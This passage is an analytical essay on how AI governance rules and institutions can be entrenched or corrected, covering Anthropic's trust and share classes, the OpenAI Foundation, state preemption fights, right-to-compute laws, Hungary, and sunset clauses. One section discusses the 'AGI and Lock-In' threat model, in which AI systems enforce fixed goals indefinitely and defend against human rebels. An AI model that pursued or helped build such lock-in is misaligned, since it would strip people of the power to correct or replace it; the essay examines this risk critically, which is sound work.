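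Litigation is also slow. The Buck petition took about two and a half years. The new Barnes building opened in 2012, ten years after the foundation first went to court. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall about sixteenfold in the time the Buck petition took, so a panel asked to correct a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be ruling on badly outdated figures. An AI panel would need a deadline of weeks or months and the power to make temporary changes. In the United States, *Slaughter* would probably let a president dismiss the members of a federal panel.

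### Trusts for a purpose that isn't charitable

A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Charitable trusts do this too, but the term usually means non-charitable ones, such as a trust to look after a grave. Common-law courts generally refused to enforce these non-charitable trusts because no beneficiary could sue the trustee. Under section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, the trust document or a court can appoint someone to enforce the purpose, for up to 21 years unless a state sets a different limit. Delaware allows purpose trusts to last indefinitely.

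| | Family trust | Charitable trust | Non-charitable purpose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A life in being plus 21 years at common law, but longer or none in many states | None | 21 years under the Code, but longer or none in some states |
| Who can enforce it | The beneficiaries | The attorney general, the settlor or someone with a special interest | A person whom the trust document or a court appoints |
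| Cy-près (section 413) | No | Yes | No |
| Deviation (section 412) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows follow the Code's official comments, as reproduced by the Kansas Judicial Council. A court can therefore update how a non-charitable purpose trust works, and under section 412 it can end the trust if, because of unforeseen circumstances, doing so would further the trust's purposes. But it can't use section 413 to replace a failed purpose with a new one.

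Whether a failed purpose gets a successor can therefore depend on whether a court considers it charitable. In *Jackson v. Phillips*, the court saved the anti-slavery fund but held that Jackson's bequest for women's rights, including the vote, was not charitable because it aimed to change the law. American law is now more tolerant of such aims. The distinction still matters for AI companies because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust and OpenAI's foundation is a charity.

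## Who can change the trusts and foundations that oversee AI companies?

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are each supposed to keep investors from pulling the company away from its mission of building AI that benefits humanity, mainly by choosing the company's directors. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the trust. OpenAI's investors have no such power over the foundation, though two state attorneys general supervise it.

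### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The purpose appears in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with Delaware, and its wording has changed. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 text promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to "the long term benefit of humanity".

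The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in September 2023, holds a single Class T share. The share carries no right to profits and has no expiry date, but it lets the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. NDTV Profit points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous commentator's reading of the certificate, Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

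The trust has five seats. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. One seat was empty in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The four trustees were national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization. Before Stubbs joined, business ethics professor Ewan Kingston worried that nobody on the trust specialized in keeping AI systems under control. Stubbs advises the government on national security, so his arrival only partly addresses that concern. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, had left the trust in April 2024.

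A vacancy on the company's board can matter even more. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive normally broke ties, so the stockholders' three directors could outvote the trust's three while the trust left the seat empty.

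### Who can end the trust?

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it explained that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic reasoned that it would need to experiment less as it gained experience, while the stakes would grow. This form of entrenchment is unusual because the rules are easiest to change while they are new.

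Outsiders can't check how hard it has become for stockholders to override Anthropic's trust. loops found no clause allowing an override in the company's certificate, as amended in September 2026. One clause allows the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. To judge how secure the trust was, outsiders would need to know the percentages required for an override and which shares count towards them.

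Anthropic's share sale then changed who holds the votes. The company published its registration filing, the S-1, on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. It sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
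|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

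A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Four people can therefore settle most questions that come before stockholders. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of Class A (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The blogger thezvi concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares may have been designed for this, since they carry votes only on certain protected matters. But those votes might only let employees block changes, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

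The founders would matter under any threshold if a vote to end the trust follows the general rule, which gives the Class F share 50.1% of the votes. All the other stockholders together could not reach even a simple majority. To end the trust, the founders would also need 33% of the Class A votes if the threshold were two-thirds of all votes, half of them if it were 75%, and about 70% if it were 85%. They would already have some of these votes, since the S-1 lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain options, as theirs (Financial Express). If the general rule applies, the share sale protected the trust from outside investors and made it depend more on the founders.

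The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, The Standard reports. The trust would still choose most directors. This could be decades away if the founders stay. An override that needs employees' Class E votes would presumably also have to change, since those shares would no longer exist.

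### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the change, but its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. It appoints every company director and can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block company actions that affect safety.

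In theory, this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, because the Foundation chooses the whole board and investors can't dismiss it. But by spring 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Directors who approve a risky release on the company's board are unlikely to overrule themselves when they meet as the Foundation.

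OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities, had a say in its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Their main conditions were that the Foundation keep its power to appoint the company's directors, that the directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that the safety committee be able to stop a release. Delaware also wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair.

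These conditions are in agreements with officials rather than in statutes, so a future attorney general could probably agree to relax them without a vote of the state legislature, though OpenAI can't drop them alone. An attorney general who thought the Foundation was neglecting its mission could also go to court. Since the Foundation is a charity, a court might use the doctrine of cy-près to redirect its assets to a similar purpose if its original purpose failed.

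Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to challenge the restructuring as a donor. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, he claimed that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business, and that they and others had unjustly enriched themselves. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal the verdict, which didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It left the two attorneys general as the people most likely to raise that question again.

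### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that such trusts and foundations can do harm if nobody can remove their members, whom they call "self-appointed mission guardians". The usual criticism is that guardians do too little because they give in to investors, founders and employee shareholders. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, since they answer to nobody and lose nothing if they are wrong.

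Their first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose members would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements privately. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered the sales inconsistent with their mission. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The directors' decision thus led Unilever, in 2022, to give the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

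The second example is OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Several of the researchers most concerned with safety later started rival companies, so Fried and Reiter think the board may well have made OpenAI less safe.

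They conclude that Anthropic was wise to let a supermajority of investors dismiss its trustees, which they call a "kill switch". Trustees who know that investors can remove them will be less inclined to start a destructive fight, and investors can end the fight if one starts. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

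Two cases are thin evidence, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. A larger problem is that the guardians lost in both cases. Unilever used its control of Ben & Jerry's operations and finances to get around the independent directors. OpenAI's investors had no legal right to remove the board, but the employees could destroy the company by leaving. One could just as well conclude that both groups of guardians failed because they had too little power.

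Still, the OpenAI case supports some kind of formal override. If powerful people will find a way to defeat the guardians anyway, a vote with a known threshold is better than a mass threat to resign, because it gives the guardians time to explain themselves and lets everyone see who overruled them.

### Does the override defeat the protection?

One objection to letting investors fire guardians is that guardians exist to overrule investors, so firing them removes the protection when it is most needed. Fried and Reiter accept much of this objection, writing that Anthropic's override makes its trustees less able to achieve their mission and more likely to do too little.

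Suppose the trustees want to delay a model, which would cost stockholders $50 billion. The delay would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would wipe out the company, worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, and cost everyone else $20 trillion. (Apart from the company's value, the numbers are invented.)

| | Expected benefit of the delay | Cost of the delay |
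|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | $15 billion | $50 billion |
| Everyone else | $200 billion | None |

The delay is worthwhile for the world, but stockholders who considered only their shares in Anthropic would vote to dismiss the trustees. If the delay cost them only $10 billion, they would keep the trustees. The stockholders' power to overrule the trust therefore matters most when safety is expensive. A stockholder who also owned shares in many other companies would lose more in a disaster and might vote differently. Anthropic's founders, who now have the largest block of votes, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This should weaken their financial motive to overrule the trust, but not their attachment to their own plans.

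The trustees would face pressure even if nobody threatened to use the override. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. A trustee who wanted directors to hold back a major model for a year would have to consider whether the company could pay those bills. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had called the company reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

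Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the trust stopped management from doing something it wanted to do. The company's decision to drop its pause pledge is a poor test of the trust's power, because it came in February 2026, two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. The trust may have influenced management in private, as Ben & Jerry's directors apparently did for two decades, or it may have done very little.

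### Correction without voters

All of these bodies are open to correction by somebody:

| Body | Who chooses its members | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | A supermajority of stockholders, or perhaps the founders and employees |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, through the courts or by agreement |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | The independent directors | In practice, Unilever, through its control of operations and finances |

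The last column doesn't list voters, but the people of Delaware and California elect their attorneys general. This gives about 12% of Americans an indirect say over OpenAI, usually in an election about crime and consumer protection. Voters elsewhere, such as in Texas or France, have no say. Under Anthropic's arrangement, Californians have no say either, unless they own shares or work for the company.

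Neither the trust nor the Foundation can stop a legislature from passing an AI law. If Congress required safety audits, Anthropic would have to comply whatever its trustees thought. The dead-hand objection that might apply to an entrenched statute therefore has little force here. But where no such law exists, a few private people decide how much risk everyone else will face, and the public can't replace them if they decide badly.

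Private guardians also can't protect the public from companies that don't have them. Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to expect many firms to install guardians voluntarily.

### A public version

A legislature could require every frontier developer to issue something like a Class T share to a public trust. The trustees would need a written purpose narrow enough for outsiders to judge whether they were following it. Elected officials would have to appoint them and fill vacancies by a deadline, because the trust can lose its majority when a seat is empty. The full terms, including the threshold for removing a trustee, would have to be public. Investors' power to override the trustees would have to pass to the legislature, perhaps with a waiting period so that a company couldn't rush a vote through while the trustees were blocking a release.

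Such a trust would raise serious legal questions in the United States. Companies would probably argue that a compulsory share took their property without compensation. A trustee who votes a share might also be exercising executive power, in which case *Slaughter* would let the president dismiss the trustees of a federal trust at will. A state could avoid that problem by creating the trust itself, but it would then be choosing directors for companies whose products affect the whole world.

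The US government already has a cruder version of such a share. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Voters can replace the president every four years. But the president can use the share without going through a trustee, so a president with such a share in an AI developer could as easily use it to reward a friendly company as to stop a dangerous model.

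## Could the same tools make a harmful rule permanent?

Most tools for entrenching a safety rule are as easy to misuse as a golden share, and people who want fewer AI rules have already tried some of these tools.

### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz led a rewrite of the ban to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, according to Inside Privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment to remove the ban, sponsored by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium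 from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The ban would have been an ordinary statute, but its supporters put it in a budget bill, which made it easier to pass than to repeal. Budget bills avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold. An ordinary repeal bill would have faced it, so 41 senators could have kept the ban in force unless a later Congress could fit the repeal into another budget bill. McGinnis and Rappaport objected to this kind of mismatch, which would have arisen here without any clause about repeal.

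Several other attempts followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main ones up to 29 November 2026, and none had become a statute by then.

| Attempt | What it does or would do | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Override state AI laws | Congress left the provision out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Has the Justice Department challenge state AI laws, and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Issued, but a later president could revoke it |
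| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A request only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Freeze state laws on how developers build models for three years | Sponsors split the draft into separate bills |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Treat state laws as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties on developers in three areas, including audits | One sponsor is rewriting it |

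The June draft was much easier to correct than the ten-year ban. Its freeze and its audit requirements for large developers would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would go further and let states keep or pass laws that protect people more than the federal one does, but not less, somewhat like California's one-way rule. Courts would again have difficulty deciding whether a mixed law was "more protective". Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues.

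Federal pressure may have changed state law even without an act of Congress. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July 2026, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. However, Brennen found no simple link to party control or to how much broadband money a state stood to lose. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

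### A right to compute

Montana adopted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires that if a government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes infringes rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts use similar words for their strictest review of laws that limit basic rights. A state compute threshold might well fail such a test because it would also cover models that turn out to be harmless.

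The act is an ordinary statute, so a later Montana legislature can repeal it by simple majority or pass an AI law that overrides it, but counties and cities can't. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview, residents asked Yellowstone County to block it, and the commission's chair said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). The county may have more power than its officials think, because the act lists preventing nuisances from data centres among the compelling interests, but a rule can deter officials as long as they are unsure what it means.

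The act could also become harder to undo than it looks. Its findings derive the right to compute from the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution. Those findings don't bind the courts, but if the state's supreme court agreed with them, repealing the statute would not remove the right.

Supporters describe the law as a balance between innovation and safety. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) praises it for requiring a way to shut down AI systems and return control to people, but legislators removed that requirement before the law was enacted. The enacted text instead requires deployers to write a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and they may write it after the system is running.

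New Hampshire came closer to real entrenchment when it considered a constitutional amendment. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025) would have amended the state constitution to say that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Its summary doesn't mention an exception for compelling interests like the one in Montana's act, so judges would have had to supply one. A House committee voted 17–0 against the amendment, and the House rejected it on 7 January 2026.

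Amending New Hampshire's constitution takes 60% of each legislative chamber and then two-thirds of voters, according to Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire voters to decide amendment to eliminate register of probate references* (2026). If the right had passed, 10 of the 24 state senators, or just over a third of voters, could have blocked its repeal. Congress could still have regulated AI in New Hampshire, because federal law overrides state constitutions.

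The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), a weaker version that would have created a similar right by statute, did better at first. It passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, and it did not become law. The American Legislative Exchange Council offers legislators in every state a model law for a right to compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The Mackinac Center also lists bills in Ohio and South Carolina.

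### Hungary's cardinal laws

Hungary has shown what happens when a party entrenches its own programme and then loses, which none of these American measures has. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. The constitution they passed the next year reserves many subjects for "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote of the members present. Hungary had already required two-thirds for some laws, but the new constitution extended the requirement to policies such as the basic rules on taxes and pensions. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in 2011 that elections mean less when a simple majority can change less policy.

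Fidesz also gave long terms to the people it chose. Constitutional Court judges serve twelve years and the prosecutor general nine, while parliament serves four. The prosecutor general can stay on after the term ends until two-thirds of parliament agrees on a successor. In 2025, less than a year before the next election, parliament chose a new prosecutor general for a term ending in 2034.

Another protection gave appointees power over the budget. While public debt is above half of GDP, parliament cannot pass a budget without the consent of a three-member Budget Council. If there is no budget by 31 March, the president may dissolve parliament. A new government with 55% of the seats might therefore have needed the consent of its predecessor's appointees to stay in office.

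Péter Magyar's Tisza party avoided this position in April 2026 by winning more than two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz had designed an electoral system that gives the largest party a big seat bonus, and this time Tisza received it. Tisza could change any cardinal law or, as it now plans to, replace the constitution. Constitutional amendments need 133 of the 199 votes in parliament. With 132 seats, Tisza would have needed another party's help, even though most Hungarians had voted for a new government.

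Tisza could change laws more easily than it could remove Fidesz's appointees, whose terms continued after Tisza won the election. It had enough votes to remove them by changing the constitution, but Fidesz had done the same to András Baka, ending his term as president of the Supreme Court more than three years early. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that this violated his rights. Firing Fidesz's appointees can therefore damage the independence of courts and prosecutors that a new government wants to restore.

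Hungary's experience is also a warning to supporters of entrenched AI rules. Two-thirds requirements did little to protect Fidesz's policies when it lost in a landslide, but they would have protected those policies well if it had lost by an ordinary margin. Tisza can now use the same requirement to protect its own choices in the new constitution.

### Could AI make a rule last for millions of years?

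Until now, entrenched rules have depended on people to enforce them, so they could weaken when judges reinterpreted a clause, officials stopped applying it, or its defenders died. Advanced AI might remove some of these ways to escape a harmful rule.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the strongest version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do at least everything a human mind can. Their argument has three steps:

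1. People could preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information. A text leaves gaps, but a digital mind that understood the goals could answer questions about new cases, and people could copy it exactly.
2. AI systems could run an institution that pursues those goals. They need not age or die, and the institution could check them against stored originals and replace any that had changed.
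3. If most of the world's economic and military power supported the institution, it could defend itself against rebels and rivals.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. This would be lock-in, when a rule, institution or set of values becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time.

Keeping more copies of the goals can make lasting corruption much less likely. Suppose each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and at the end of the year the majority of copies restores the others. With three copies, at least two would have to fail in the same year, which would happen about once in 330,000 years. With nine copies, at least five would have to fail, or about once in 8 trillion years.

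But this works only if the copies fail independently. If all nine have the same flaw, the majority will restore the error. If a shared flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing each year, the institution would last at most about 10,000 years on average, however many copies it kept, though that is still far longer than any constitution has lasted.

The first two steps also assume that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, even in unforeseen situations, which nobody yet knows how to do. The third step assumes overwhelming power, so it would not apply to one country's AI law while other countries remained free to compete. The founders might also choose goals that allow revision, in which case the institution would preserve the power to change its rules.

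In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues more broadly that events this century could make some distant futures lastingly more likely than others, even if no single institution fixes everything in place. Possible causes include AI-enforced institutions, rulers who live for an extremely long time, technology for designing the values of later generations, and control of resources in space by whoever gets there first.

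One natural objection is that the effects of political choices usually fade, as when empires fall or people reject their grandparents' beliefs. MacAskill replies that they fade for reasons such as death and competition, which advanced technology could weaken. This is a fair reply, but nobody can test a prediction about the next million years, and people may discover new ways to change institutions as well as to preserve them. His argument gives a reason to guard against lock-in but doesn't establish how likely it is.

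The danger also exists over periods much shorter than millions of years. If incorruptible AI systems had enforced Prohibition, New York could not have abandoned enforcement ten years before repeal. Good enforcement is valuable if a rule is right, but it removes a crude way of correcting a wrong one. Supporters of an entrenched AI rule therefore have a reason to keep humans in charge of enforcing it, especially if they value the rule as protection against an irreversible catastrophe.

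### Systems that later governments inherit

A harmful rule could also persist through something as ordinary as office software. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that uses AI to help make administrative decisions. To make those decisions reviewable, the government writes standard criteria that determine which ones pass and which get flagged. A later government inherits the system. If its leader wants to weaken democratic checks, officials can keep revising a proposal until it passes.

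In the basic model, the chance that such a leader finds a harmful action that passes review and stays in force long enough to matter is

*p* = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*)).

Here *x* is the share of official decisions that go through the system, *s* is how standardized its criteria are, μ₀ is the risk that exists without the system, and η is larger when safeguards are weaker. With invented values of μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 1, the results are:

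| Situation | *x* | *s* | Chance of success (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a push to modernize | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13% |
| After the push | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| After a democratic government's partial repair | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |

The last row illustrates Peterson's result about persistence. A crisis or budget squeeze can lead a government to expand the system. Later, a democratic government may want to make it safer, but agencies now depend on it, and each repair costs more than the last. The government stops when another repair isn't worth the cost, even though no law prevents it from going further. The risk may then remain well above its original level.

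In the model, early standardization can also reduce the total risk, because clear records make openly illegal acts easier to detect. Further standardization may help insiders more than it helps the people checking them. Peterson recommends keeping the records while limiting who can test proposals against the system, separating reviewers from the officials who carry out decisions, and reversing abuses more quickly.

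This result is theoretical. Peterson has no data showing that governments behave this way, and the paper's predictions are untested, including one that governments will only partly dismantle such systems after a crisis. The model also concerns governments' own use of AI, so applying it to AI safety law is a further step, though a plausible one. For example, if a regulator used AI to review developers' safety reports, a later government might inherit a review process that it disliked but couldn't afford to replace.

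### The same device in an opponent's hands

These cases suggest that anyone who wants to entrench an AI safety rule could test the idea by asking whether they would accept an opponent using the same device. In Yellowstone County, opponents of the data centre gathered more than 7,000 signatures for a rule requiring two-thirds of county voters to approve any such project, according to Vanderby. They could ask whether they would accept a rule requiring the same majority to approve any restriction on such a project.

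The test matters because people are usually more confident in their own rules than in rules in general. Suppose a supporter of AI safety law is 95% sure that her side's rule is good and thinks an opponent's rule has a 20% chance of being good. If each side is equally likely to use the device, the chance that it will protect a good rule is only 57.5%. That is below the two-thirds required when a bad rule does twice as much harm as a good one does good, even though her own rule easily meets that threshold.

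She could object that a rule against extinction deserves more protection than a rule that helps companies make money. That may be true, but her opponents may believe that their rule protects freedom or saves lives through faster medical research, and Waldron would stress that they may believe this in good faith. A device can't treat the two rules differently unless somebody has the power to decide which claim is right, and her opponents might control that decision too.

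The test is less useful when the device already exists, because even if safety advocates did not seek a constitutional amendment, their opponents could still propose one, as they did in New Hampshire. The test is most useful for a new device, such as a doctrine that lets Congress require a two-thirds vote to repeal its statutes. Many people could accept a year's delay before any major change to AI law, whichever side wanted the change. Far fewer would accept the two-thirds doctrine, or let an opponent's AI systems enforce a rule that nobody could switch off.

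## Can a rule be hard to repeal now and open to correction later?

Several designs make a rule hard to repeal quickly but leave the final decision to a later majority. One is a year's delay before any major change to AI law. These designs differ in who has to act and in what happens if nobody does.

| Design | Who acts | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by renewing the rule | Before a set date | The rule ends |
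| Two votes | Two successive legislatures, by voting for repeal | Before and after an election | The rule stays |
| Falling threshold | The legislature, by a share of votes that shrinks on set dates | At any time | The rule stays but becomes easier to repeal |
| Safety test | Experts certify a result, then a simple majority can repeal | Once the evidence is in | The rule stays |
| Duty to vote | A reviewer reports, then the legislature must vote | On set dates | The rule usually stays |

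### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) recounts Elbridge Gerry's argument in the First Congress that without an end date, the president or a single house could block a law's repeal. With an end date, either can block its renewal instead.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting an AI safety law on a given date, and decide independently. A permanent law has a 97% chance of surviving, because repeal requires all three to want it. A law with a sunset clause that expires on that date has only a 34% chance, because renewal requires all three to want it. The real gap would be smaller, because one party often controls all three. Even so, a sunset clause on its own is closer to the opposite of entrenchment. It protects the law only before the expiry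 date, when, as Gersen points out, opponents have little reason to spend money on repealing a law that will soon expire anyway.

Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to declare its view "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". But a law can also expire without a vote in both chambers. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed in September 2004 without a House vote on extending it. The Senate had voted 52 to 47 that March to extend the ban, but as part of a bill that it then rejected. A study for the Justice Department that year had found that renewal would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best. The lapse may therefore have been reasonable, but it didn't require the House to take a public position.

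Congress has voted on surveillance powers many more times. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets US agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. For almost two decades, members of both parties have wanted to require officials to get specific court approval before searching the collection for an American's messages. They failed again to win that requirement in April 2026, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

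*House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) describes how the House rejected a five-year renewal that month, blocked an 18-month one and settled for a ten-day extension. Congress then added 45 more days. The House had passed modest reforms, including prison terms for deliberate misuse, but Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate wouldn't take up the bill. *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in June the dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting intelligence chief threatened the next extension. The House failed to pass it on 11 June, a day before the deadline (*House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, Roll Call, 2026).

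In these months expiry mostly postponed the dispute and gave legislators something to bargain with over other matters. Legislators could likewise withhold renewal of an AI safety law with a sunset clause to win concessions elsewhere. But expiry has sometimes led to real changes. Congress had renewed a section of the PATRIOT Act several times before Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The section expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection.

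Congress can also renew a law without updating it. The Voting Rights Act required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In 2006, after long hearings, Congress renewed this requirement for 25 years, with a Senate vote of 98 to 0. But it still chose the states and counties with a formula based on data from 1972 and earlier, and the Supreme Court struck that formula down in 2013. Legislators could also renew an AI law by a huge majority and leave an obsolete compute threshold in it.

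Scholars disagree about how much sunsets help. Gersen favours them for newly recognized risks, because legislators can act quickly and decide again when they know more, but his case study of laws passed after the September 2001 attacks led him to a "somewhat mixed review". Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets don't usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. About half of the American states passed general sunset laws for their agencies from 1976 onwards, and most soon lost enthusiasm because the reviews cost a lot and achieved little. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds more benefit where the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice.

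According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse. If the lapse of an AI audit law would leave no rules at all, companies that disliked audits could wait for it to expire. If the lapse would also free the states to write their own rules, the same companies might prefer renewal. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act had this structure, since its audit duties and its freeze on state laws would have expired together.

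### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden already changes its constitution through two parliamentary votes with an election between them, and Greece does the same with larger majorities. This protects a rule from being repealed in a short panic, and voters can use the election to remove legislators who want repeal.

A majority could defeat the purpose by voting just before an election and again just after it. Sweden prevents this by normally requiring a proposal to reach parliament at least nine months before the election. A harder problem is that few elections are decided by one law. A party might win because of the economy and then claim that voters had approved the repeal. The election also gives lobbyists an obvious target, and AI super PACs have already spent heavily on elections.

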